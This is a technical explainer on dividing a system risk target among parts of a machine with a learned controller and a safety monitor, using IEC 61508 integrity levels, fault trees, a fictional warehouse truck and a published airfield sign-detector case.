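# Allocating a system-level risk target to a learned controller backed by safety monitors

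## Risk targets, learned controllers and safety monitors

In risk allocation, safety engineers divide a machine's *system target* among its parts. The system target is the highest tolerable rate or probability of one defined harmful event, such as a collision that injures someone. The portion assigned to one component, or to one chain of events, is its *share*. Engineers have done this for relays and valves for decades. It gets harder when one of the parts is a *learned controller*, a control policy or perception-and-control component that engineers trained instead of writing from a specification. Nobody can read such a controller line by line and confirm that it is correct, so designers often back it with a *monitor*, a separate component that detects a dangerous action or state and triggers a safe response. A monitor that physically blocks the action is an *interlock*. How much failure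 the designers can allow the controller depends on how good the monitor is and on whether the two tend to fail together.

### Rates per hour and probabilities per use

Risk targets take two forms. For a machine that runs continuously, engineers set a rate of harmful events per hour of operation. For commercial aviation, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion flight hours. For a device that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve, engineers set a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average probability that the protective function does not work when needed.

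A constant rate λ over t hours gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of at least one event. This is close to λt when λt is small, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour over 2,000 hours gives a probability of about 0.002. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) has no time unit, so converting it to a rate of harm requires knowing how often demands arrive. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the conversion as hazard rate = demand rate × PFD. With one demand a year and a PFD of 0.005, the hazardous event happens on average once in 200 years. The result is a rate because the PFD is a dimensionless probability. Multiplying two hourly rates gives a number per hour squared, which is not a rate unless it is also multiplied by a duration.

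Per-demand and per-hour measures are therefore "not interchangeable" (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*), and units are easy to confuse even in careful work. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from a target of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for a learned component that detects "No Entry" signs on an airfield, and halves it by assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs per flight. The paper gives the result, 2 × 10⁻⁴, sometimes per flight and sometimes per taxi operation. A flight normally has a taxi at each end, so the two readings differ by a factor of two.

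### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has an on-demand band, for functions that face less than one demand a year on average, and an hourly band, for functions that face one or more demands a year or work continuously as part of normal operation. In Lundteigen's table of the bands, each band includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

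| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns agree at the border between the two modes. A year has 8,760 hours, so one demand a year at a PFD of 0.01 works out at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, almost exactly the lower end of the SIL 1 hourly band. Away from that border, the columns diverge quickly. A function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is well within the SIL 3 on-demand band, but at ten demands an hour it lets through 5 × 10⁻³ hazardous events per hour, which is 500 times the ceiling of the weakest hourly band. This matters for learned controllers because a busy one may trigger its monitor many times a day.

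The ends of the table also limit, in practice, how much credit a designer can claim for a single function. A function with a PFD above 0.1 does not qualify for any SIL, and Lundteigen reports that engineers regard a PFD below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic and redesign instead. Some industries exclude SIL 4, although railway signalling relies on it.

### Random and systematic failures

A *random hardware failure* comes from wear or chance physical damage. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) attributes the randomness to the many influences on a part, including its material, load and use. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but a laboratory can cycle many relays and measure how often they stick.

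A *systematic failure* comes from a flaw in design, data or requirements, and it repeats whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing the part with a new one of the same design does not remove the flaw. Hardware can fail this way too, but all software failures are systematic because code does not wear out.

For this reason, engineers have long given hardware a numerical target and software a required level of development rigour. Pai explains that civil aviation guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software. They prescribe a *development assurance level*, which sets how thoroughly a team must look for and correct its own errors, and which rises with the severity of the harm a failure could cause. Logic errors in conventional software do not appear in the fault tree, the diagram that combines component failures into a system failure. Similarly, each SIL in IEC 61508 has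 both a numerical band and a list of methods that gets stricter as the level rises. For instance, the standard strongly recommends static analysis of error-prone parts of a programming language only from SIL 3 upwards. According to Lundteigen, the standard uses levels as well as numbers because PFD calculations do not cover every type of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to write the software.

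The convention has a conceptual justification and a practical one. For the first, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) reports that standards set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically and not at random. For the second, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) says that nobody has a workable way to determine the failure probability of new software, and that the statistical method in an annex of IEC 61508 requires a record of earlier use of exactly the same program. The practical justification is much stronger, because systematic failures can still have a probability.

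### Why a fixed trained model can have a failure probability

Take a model whose training is over and whose parameters no longer change. Such a model is deterministic in Pai's sense: the same input always produces the same response, so for any given input the model is always right or always wrong. There are no dice inside it. The chance lies in which inputs turn up. If Pr(x) is the probability that the world presents input x, and 1_f(x) equals 1 when the model f gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, then

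Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr(x).

The failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs. Zhao uses the same sum for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a deterministic program and calls the distribution of inputs the *operational profile*.

A model's failure probability depends on the setting in which it is used, so the figure means little unless the setting is stated too. Suppose a model errs on just one kind of scene. If that scene makes up one input in 10,000, the failure probability is 10⁻⁴. At a site where the scene makes up one input in 100, the same model has a failure probability of 10⁻². Learned components are especially exposed to this problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that statistical learning tends to trade worse performance on rare cases for a low overall error rate,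 so errors rise when rare cases become common.

The same sum applies to ordinary software, which *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* models as a deterministic mapping with random inputs. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. Handwritten code therefore has a failure rate too, but for carefully built code it is probably too small to measure before release, and rigour is a tolerable substitute for measurement.

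For a learned component, the arguments favour a numerical target over reliance on rigour. Leftover faults are likely, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* adds that good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger them. Rigour is also harder to apply, because the training data stand in for the specification and, as the National Academies note, can never cover every combination of inputs. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, say that learned components suffer from random as well as systematic errors, and that their specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. On the account above, "random" is slightly imprecise because the randomness belongs to the inputs, but the recommendation still holds. Pai expects aviation rules to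 require both a level of rigour and a numerical target for learned components.

Pai's sign detector provides an example of such a number. The component examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the underlying network detects it in at least six. To keep the probability of missing a sign below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of single images. This lenient requirement assumes that the twelve images are independent. If glare that hid the sign in one image hid it in all twelve, the component would miss 12.4% of signs, about 600 times the target.

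### Controller, monitor, fallback and actuator

In the usual arrangement, a learned controller proposes an action and a monitor checks it against the state of the machine and its surroundings. If the action passes the check, it goes to the actuator, such as the brakes or the motor drive. If it fails, a fallback action, often a plain stop, replaces it. Both actions depend on the same actuator, so a seized brake makes both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

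The arrangement has different names in different communities. *Run-time assurance* is the broad aerospace term. Hobbs and colleagues describe a performance-driven primary controller and a separate mechanism that changes its commands only when safety requires it. They open with the case of an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in that case was a human, but the mechanism would have worked the same way with a neural network because it does not depend on how the primary controller is built.

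Such a mechanism has to act early. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can still avoid breaking one. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. The monitor has to intervene before the machine leaves the smaller set, whose boundary depends on what the fallback can do.

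*Simplex* is the version in which the monitor hands control to a second controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the backup as simple and verifiable. The backup can also be much less capable than the advanced controller because it need not do the same job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. The Boeing 777 is an example from before the era of learned controllers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope.

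In work on self-driving cars, the same parts are called the *doer*, *checker* and *fallback*. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add a selector, which approves the doer's output, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a minimal-risk state. Reliability engineers use the more abstract term *one-out-of-two* for a system with two channels, either of which is enough to keep it safe, so harm requires both to fail. The term originally suggested two similar channels, such as two pressure sensors wired to the same trip. A learned controller and its monitor do quite different jobs, and the term fits them only in that harm requires the controller to take a dangerous action and the monitor to miss it.

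For a controller backed by a monitor, a *demand* is an occasion on which the controller does something that would cause harm unless the monitor acts. The *miss probability* is the probability that the monitor fails to prevent the harm, given a demand, and *coverage* is one minus that. A *false trip* is an unnecessary intervention. Salako and Muhammad give an example log of 50,000 monitor decisions that contains two missed interventions and two false alarms. Dividing the two misses by 50,000 would understate the miss probability, because most decisions concern harmless actions and so are not demands. If only 20 of the decisions had called for intervention, the miss probability would be 10%.

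### The cost budget in constrained reinforcement learning

Designers who train a controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results) can also build a limit into the training. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, every step yields a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for each dangerous action and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected total reward, E[Σ r], while keeping the expected total cost over an episode, E[Σ c], at or below a limit d, called the *cost budget*. The algorithm accepts any number for d, so the designer has to know which part of the system target it represents. If the cost counts every dangerous action, including those the monitor would stop, d limits demands on the monitor. If it counts only harm that occurs with the monitor running, d limits harm. With a miss probability of 0.01 and a share of 10⁻⁶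 harmful events per episode, the right budget is 10⁻⁴ for the demand count and 10⁻⁶ for the harm count. Using 10⁻⁴ for the harm count allows a hundred times too much harm, while using 10⁻⁶ for the demand count makes the limit a hundred times stricter than the share requires. Setting d from the whole system target leaves no share for the brakes and the sensors.

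## Dividing a failure budget with a fault tree

Before engineers can limit the controller's failures, they have to work out how much of the system target the other parts need. They usually do this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from one harmful event, the *top event*, and works backwards to the failures that can cause it. The failures at the bottom, which the engineers do not break down further, are *basic events*. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it on a ballistic missile.

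NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) points out that a fault tree covers only those causes of its top event that the analyst considers realistic.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

*Gates* connect the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The output of a voting gate occurs if at least k of its N inputs occur.

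Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with one bus, one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It needs the bus, the power supply, at least one processor and at least two memory units to run. A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and a *minimal cut set* is a cut set that contains no smaller one. The computer has six minimal cut sets: the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three pairs of memory units. The list shows that losing the power supply alone stops the computer. This is harder to see in the drawing of the fault tree, where the same power supply appears twice below an AND gate, once under each processor, as if there were two separate units.

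For an OR gate with inputs A and B, the probability of the output is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Engineers usually drop the last term and add the two probabilities. The sum is never too low, whether or not A and B are independent, so any error is on the safe side. For two independent failures, each with probability 0.01, the sum is 0.02 and the exact answer is 0.0199.

For an AND gate,

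P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If failures A and B are independent, the probability that both occur is P(A) × P(B), so an AND gate combines two failures of probability 0.01 into one of 0.0001. This large reduction is why *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes AND gates as a safety feature. But if B always occurs when A does, the probability of both is P(A), or 0.01, which is a hundred times higher. When failures tend to occur together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives a figure that is too low. Assuming independence is then safe at an OR gate but can be badly unsafe at an AND gate, the kind that combines a learned controller's failure with its monitor's.

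Engineers estimate the probability of the top event by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results. This sum is called the *rare-event approximation* because it ignores the chance that two cut sets occur at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, also give the formula 1 − ∏(1 − Qⱼ), where Qⱼ is the probability of cut set j. It would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but they usually are not, because one basic event can belong to several of them. Suppose the top event requires A and either B or C, and each has a probability of 0.1. Both cut sets contain A. Adding their probabilities gives 0.02, the formula gives 0.0199, and the true value is 0.019. If each event's probability is 0.001 instead, the simple sum is only 0.05% too high, which is far less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

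Rates of rare events add at an OR gate. At an AND gate between a controller and its monitor, one input is the rate of controller failures and the other is the probability that the monitor fails given that the controller has failed.

### A warehouse truck with four branches

This example uses a fictional driverless truck, with invented numbers, that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot. A learned policy steers the truck and sets its speed. A laser scanner watches the floor ahead, and if a person or an object enters its protective field, a separate circuit cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The system target is 10⁻⁶ harmful collisions per hour. At that rate, one truck running continuously would average one such collision about every 114 years, while a fleet of 100 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year, would average one every two years.

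| Branch | Share (harmful collisions per hour) |
|---|---|
| Brake failure | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Harm from false trips | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The policy makes a dangerous move AND the stop does not prevent the harm | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reserve | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| System target | 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ |

The branches meet at an OR gate, so their rates add. The brakes have their own branch because the policy and the protective stop both depend on them, just as the two processors both depend on one power supply. Also counting a brake failure as a failure of the stop would subtract it from the budget twice.

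False trips are on the list because a truck that brakes hard for no reason can be hit by the truck behind it. The scanner therefore lowers the risk in one branch and raises it in another. If the engineers enlarge its protective field, the scanner will catch more of the policy's dangerous moves but stop the truck more often for a harmless shelf corner.

The branch with the policy in it contains an AND gate. If r is the rate of dangerous moves per hour and m is the miss probability of the stop, the branch meets its share when

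r × m ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The right value of m is the one for the moves this policy actually makes, which may be the ones the scanner handles worst.

### From the target down to the parts

The crudest way to divide a target is into equal shares. After setting aside the truck's reserve, the engineers would give each of the three remaining branches about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Equal shares are a reasonable first allocation when engineers know little about the parts, but keeping them tends to give easy parts more budget than they need and difficult parts too little. For the truck, false trips would receive nearly three times their share in the table, and the policy's branch would receive about half of its share.

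Engineers can instead begin with what each part is likely to achieve. Suppose they estimate 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the brakes, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for false trips and 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and stop together. The total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the budget is only 8 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying each estimate by two-thirds produces the shares in the table, but this only works if every branch can improve by a third. If the brakes come from a catalogue and the supplier has nothing better, their share stays at 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the other two branches have to fit into the remaining 5 × 10⁻⁷.

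A supplier may also have to choose a figure before it knows what machine its component will go into. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how this works under ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard covering hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. The supplier assumes an allowed rate for its component's shortcomings and documents it with the conditions of use. The vehicle maker must then check whether that rate fits into its own fault tree.

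The initial division usually has to be revised, however it was chosen. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends using what-if calculations and sensitivity analysis to find the most practical set of basic-event probabilities that still meets the target. On the truck, halving the rate of brake failures would free 1 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget. Halving the stop's miss probability would free 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, because that probability multiplies the policy's entire branch. If the two improvements cost about the same, the money should go into the stop, provided that the change does not cause many more false trips.

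The reserve covers causes missing from the tree and estimates that turn out too optimistic. There is no formula for its size. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against omitting the reserve. They call computed probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower fictitious and say such figures generally show only that the analysts have missed more likely causes.

Engineers can sometimes quantify a risk that a reserve would otherwise have to cover. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* does this for use outside a component's intended scope. Its example is a stop-sign recogniser for German roads, with a target of 0.002 for the probability of missing a sign without giving a warning. The recogniser may end up outside its scope because the car crosses into France or the signs are redesigned. The paper supposes that this affects 0.05% of uses and, since nobody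 can test everything outside the scope, assumes that the recogniser fails every time. This uses up a quarter of the target, leaving about 0.0015 for failures within the scope. If 0.2% of uses were outside the scope, they would use up the whole target.

Once the team has measurements, it enters them in the tree and recalculates the total from the bottom up. Suppose the measured values are 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the truck's brakes, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for false trips and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy's branch. False trips exceed their share by 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the total is 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the truck meets its target. The other two branches are together under their shares by exactly the same amount, so the team can redraw the shares without using the reserve.

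Correct addition doesn't help if the tree is wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest tracing the smallest cut sets on the system diagram to confirm that they cause the top event, and searching failure records for events missing from the tree. If the total is still too high after these checks, the design has to change. When a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, NASA instead turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

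The division in the table is one of many that meet the target. The engineers could move 1 × 10⁻⁷ from the brakes to the policy's branch and the total would still be 10⁻⁶. They have even more freedom at the AND gate, where any r and m with a small enough product will do. They can use the fault tree to check whether a proposed division meets the target, but to choose among the divisions that do, they need to know what each part costs and how reliable it can be made.

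### A sign detector as a basic event

Pai traces a target from an aircraft function down to a test requirement for a neural network. The function warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area behind a No Entry sign. Pilots already have to look out for these signs, so the warning is an extra layer of protection, and an earlier safety assessment of the system rated its failure as minor. The objective for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

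The fault tree in that earlier assessment allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and the detector's share is half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With an average flight of four hours, the full allocation is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, so the detector's share is a twentieth of the objective. Comparing 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly with 10⁻³ gives a fifth because it ignores the difference in units.

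Pai also corrects the tree. The earlier assessment treated a missing warning as the loss of the warning function, but a warning can also be missing while the system is available, when the camera and computer work perfectly and the network does not recognise the sign. Pai adds this to the tree as a basic event, classed as insufficient performance. He departs from the convention of listing only hardware failures, arguing that a fixed model has a failure probability too. The system has a single channel, so the failure of any element disables it, and no AND gate reduces the detector's contribution to the system's failure probability.

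The detector does have some redundancy in time. Because it needs only six detections in twelve images, it misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and the images are independent, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of twelve. This is the formula behind the limit of 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the share.

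The allowance depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, requiring five detections would let the network miss about 17% of images, and requiring seven would let it miss only about 8%. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier to confirm a sign that is not there. Pai leaves false detections to later work and acknowledges that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

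### Twelve images of one sign

The formula treats the twelve images as independent chances to see the sign, but Pai's figures suggest they are far from independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers about 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The twelve images therefore show the same sign within little more than a second, in the same light and with the same dirt on it.

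Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. These signs alone produce a miss probability of 10⁻³, five times the detector's share, while all the other signs add only 5 × 10⁻⁵. Yet the miss rate per image rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009. If the network misses ordinary signs at a rate of 0.099 instead of 0.1, it still meets the requirement of 0.1, and a tester who counts errors image by image would not notice the problem.

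The network can exceed its share even if it detects every sign in some images. If it misses half the images of 1% of signs, it will fail to confirm about 39% of those signs. The overall miss probability is then close to 4 × 10⁻³, almost twenty times the share, while the average miss rate per image can still be 0.1. If the miss rate for ordinary signs is 0.1 per image, the network can always miss at most one sign in about 6,700 and stay within the share.

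Pai anticipates the objection and concedes that the images are correlated, which violates the formula's independence condition. Pai argues that the requirements meet the objective by construction, and that the formula is only for setting requirements, not verifying them. Testers must use realistic, correlated image sequences, and they may not put a measured miss rate into the formula and declare that the detector passes.

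Keeping the formula out of verification is a safeguard. The paper makes the share itself, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, one of its requirements, and a team that tests this on whole approaches to real signs will find the faded ones if it tests enough of them. The claim about construction is weaker. The figure of 0.1 follows from the share only if the images are independent, so with real images a network can meet one requirement and fail the other. The per-image requirement is therefore at best a preliminary filter, and the test on signs should decide whether the network is acceptable.

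The paper's sample size has the same limitation. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over n independent samples is likely to stray from the true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the error the tester will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. The paper notes that this number is pessimistic in one respect, because the inequality has to hold for any distribution of the data. But the samples must be independent, so twelve images from one approach do not count as twelve samples. An estimate that may be off by 0.012 also cannot detect the effect of the faded signs, which shift the average by 0.0009. If each sample came from a separate approach, the team would need most of the approaches required to test the share directly, which takes about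 34,500 without a miss for similar confidence.

### Other ways to bring learned components into the tree

Dong and colleagues build the tree from a *hazard and operability study*, in which a group of experts applies guide words such as "no" or "too much" to a system's intended behaviour and asks what would follow. They turn the results into chains of events from cause to consequence, and then into a fault tree whose basic events can be particular kinds of misclassification. This separates errors that can hurt someone from errors that only waste time. For example, misclassifying a red traffic light as green belongs in the tree, while misclassifying a green light as red mainly affects performance.

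In Dong and colleagues' method, the classifier's share can be revised. If the classifier's assessed failure probability is too high, the team retrains and reassesses it, and may also change other components to bring the whole system within its target. Pai takes the share as given and works down from it, giving more detail on how single errors add up to a missed sign. Both methods make the independence assumption. Dong and colleagues measure the probability of misclassification per random input, and their definition treats successive inputs as independent. That is probably harmless for estimating an average, but the measure gives no information about errors that occur in runs.

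In the car industry, the same problem appears as a gap between two standards. ISO 26262 deals with departures from specified behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) reports that this standard does not yet cover the insufficiencies of AI components well, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them. Zeller, in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, proposes a single tree for both failures and insufficiencies. Combining them makes sense for budgeting because a collision does the same harm whether or not a part failed. A tree that included only broken parts would omit most of what can go wrong with the truck's policy.

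ISO 21448 also links each insufficiency to a *triggering condition*, the circumstance that exposes it. This suggests that the sign detector is better drawn as two branches. One covers faded signs, with a probability of 10⁻³ that a sign is faded and a probability of 1 that the network then misses it. The other covers ordinary signs, at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The drawing then makes the excess over the share obvious, but someone has to think of faded signs before they can be given a branch.

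Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, addresses the problem through requirements that go beyond an average failure rate. They can limit the number of successive errors or require errors to be spread evenly over classes of input. For the sign detector, the team could require the network to miss all twelve images of at most one sign in 10,000, which would hold the total at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ if the miss rate for ordinary signs stays at 0.1 per image. A network that misses half the images of 1% of signs would still meet that limit, but it would fail the even-spread requirement if the testers had made those signs a separate class.

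## How much of the budget a monitored controller can use

At the truck's AND gate, the rate of dangerous moves r multiplied by the miss probability m has to stay within the branch's share. Dividing by m gives the controller's allowance:

r ≤ share / m.

If the protective stop has a miss probability of 10⁻³, the policy may make 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, or one every 2,000 hours. This rate is 500 times the target for the whole truck, but the truck can still meet that target because only one such move in a thousand ends in a harmful collision.

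Without the stop, m is 1 and the policy is allowed only the share itself, one dangerous move in two million hours. Lundteigen calls the reciprocal of the PFD the *risk reduction factor*, and the allowance is the share multiplied by that factor, here 1,000. An error in m therefore changes the allowance by the same factor. If the stop actually misses one dangerous move in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, a policy that uses its full allowance causes 5 × 10⁻⁶ harmful collisions per hour, five times the system target from this branch alone.

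A good monitor loosens the limit on the controller but does not remove it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes an arrangement in which engineers treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop the monitor to the integrity level originally assigned to that component. The arrangement requires that the two be sufficiently independent and that engineers analyse failures that could affect both or spread from one to the other. Even then, the truck's policy needs a numerical limit. If it made one dangerous move an hour, the stop would need a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, far below the PFD of 10⁻⁵ at which engineers give up and redesign.

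The rate r is usually lower than the rate at which the learned component makes mistakes. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, compares two trained neural networks that use a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an unmanned aircraft has strayed from the runway centre line. One network had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made substantial errors further out on the other side. Both performed satisfactorily in simulation because the simple steering controller that used their estimates tolerated the errors. Counting every wrong estimate as a demand would have made both networks look much more dangerous than they were.

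### What the stop has to get right

The stop prevents harm only if the scanner detects the hazard, the stop begins early enough, standing still is safe, and the brakes work. If any of these conditions fails, the result is a miss. Brake failures have their own branch, but the contributions of the other three add up, as at an OR gate, and their total has to stay within 10⁻³.

Detection is easiest when a sensor directly measures the quantity in the safety rule. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser senses, which is how the truck's scanner works. A car's emergency braking system needs more information, because it should stop for a pedestrian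 but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish them. The monitor then has to check the output of the learned perception system, which is much harder.

Published detection rates for such monitors often don't measure the miss probability that the allowance depends on. Much of the research tests whether a monitor flags inputs that differ from the training data. In their survey, Ferreira and Guérin point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend testing whether the monitor flags wrong outputs instead. The resulting rate is closer to the miss probability but still not equivalent, because a monitor could flag 99% of wrong outputs and miss most of the few that lead to a collision.

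Whether the truck stops in time depends partly on the controller. Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres per second, the scanner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the brakes slow the truck by 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so a protective field of 2 metres is long enough. At 2.5 metres per second the truck needs 2.3 metres, which is more than the field provides. A policy that learns to drive faster can therefore raise the miss probability without any change to the scanner. To keep the credit for the stop, the engineers have to lengthen the field with speed or have a separate circuit cap the speed.

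Some detection methods for neural networks may also be too slow for a moving machine. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some methods need several network runs for each input, either to compare the answers of several networks (an ensemble) or to test whether small changes to the input change the answer.

After the monitor detects a hazard, the machine needs a safe state to move to. Most of the monitoring studies in the survey end with an alert and do not examine what the machine should do next, so their detection rates are at best an upper limit on coverage. A plain stop can receive so much credit on a warehouse truck because standing still is safe for the truck in most situations. Emergency braking may be dangerous for a car on a motorway, and returning control to a human driver is hazardous when the driver has to react fast.

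A fallback that keeps the machine moving creates other problems. He and Schumann switch the aircraft to a separately assured fallback if no network is performing adequately. The switch must avoid sudden changes that could damage the aircraft, and it must not switch repeatedly between components. They phase in the change to soften it, but this takes time, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

A larger allowance for the policy can also lead to more emergency stops, which would require more reliable brakes. The brakes' branch has a share of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so at 5 × 10⁻⁴ stops per hour the brakes may fail in at most four stops out of 10,000, even if no other brake failure ever causes harm. If the engineers had started with a scanner whose miss probability was 0.01 and then bought the present one, the policy's allowance would have risen tenfold. The requirement on the brakes would have become ten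 times stricter if the policy used all of that allowance.

### Dangerous moves outside the monitor's scope

The monitor was not designed to stop every dangerous move. For example, the truck might take a corner too fast with its forks raised, so that a pallet slides off and hits someone standing beside the truck. The scanner would not react, because it monitors the floor ahead. Such a move belongs directly under an OR gate, where no second factor reduces its contribution to the risk, so it counts in full against the budget.

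If a fraction u of the policy's dangerous moves is outside the scanner's scope, and m is the miss probability for the rest, the branch meets its share when

r × [u + (1 − u) × m] ≤ share.

| Fraction outside the scope | Allowed dangerous moves per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 1% of dangerous moves outside the scanner's scope, the policy loses more than nine-tenths of its allowance. Even a scanner that never missed anything in its field would raise the allowance only from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers would do better to add a simple interlock that limits speed in turns when the forks are up.

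These moves are also demands, so a correctly measured miss probability would already include them. Engineers can easily leave them out if they test the scanner only with obstacles placed in its field. The *dependent fraction*, the share of demands whose cause also disables the monitor, reduces the allowance in the same way.

### Demands per year and demands per test

If the truck runs continuously, 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour is about 4.4 a year. This exceeds the low-demand limit of one demand a year, so IEC 61508 rates the stop by dangerous failures per hour instead of by PFD. The older edition of the standard also allowed no more than two demands for each *proof test*, a periodic check that reveals hidden failures. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, applies both limits to the low-demand formula. If the engineers test the truck's scanner every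 1,000 hours, the stop easily meets the limit per test but still exceeds the yearly one.

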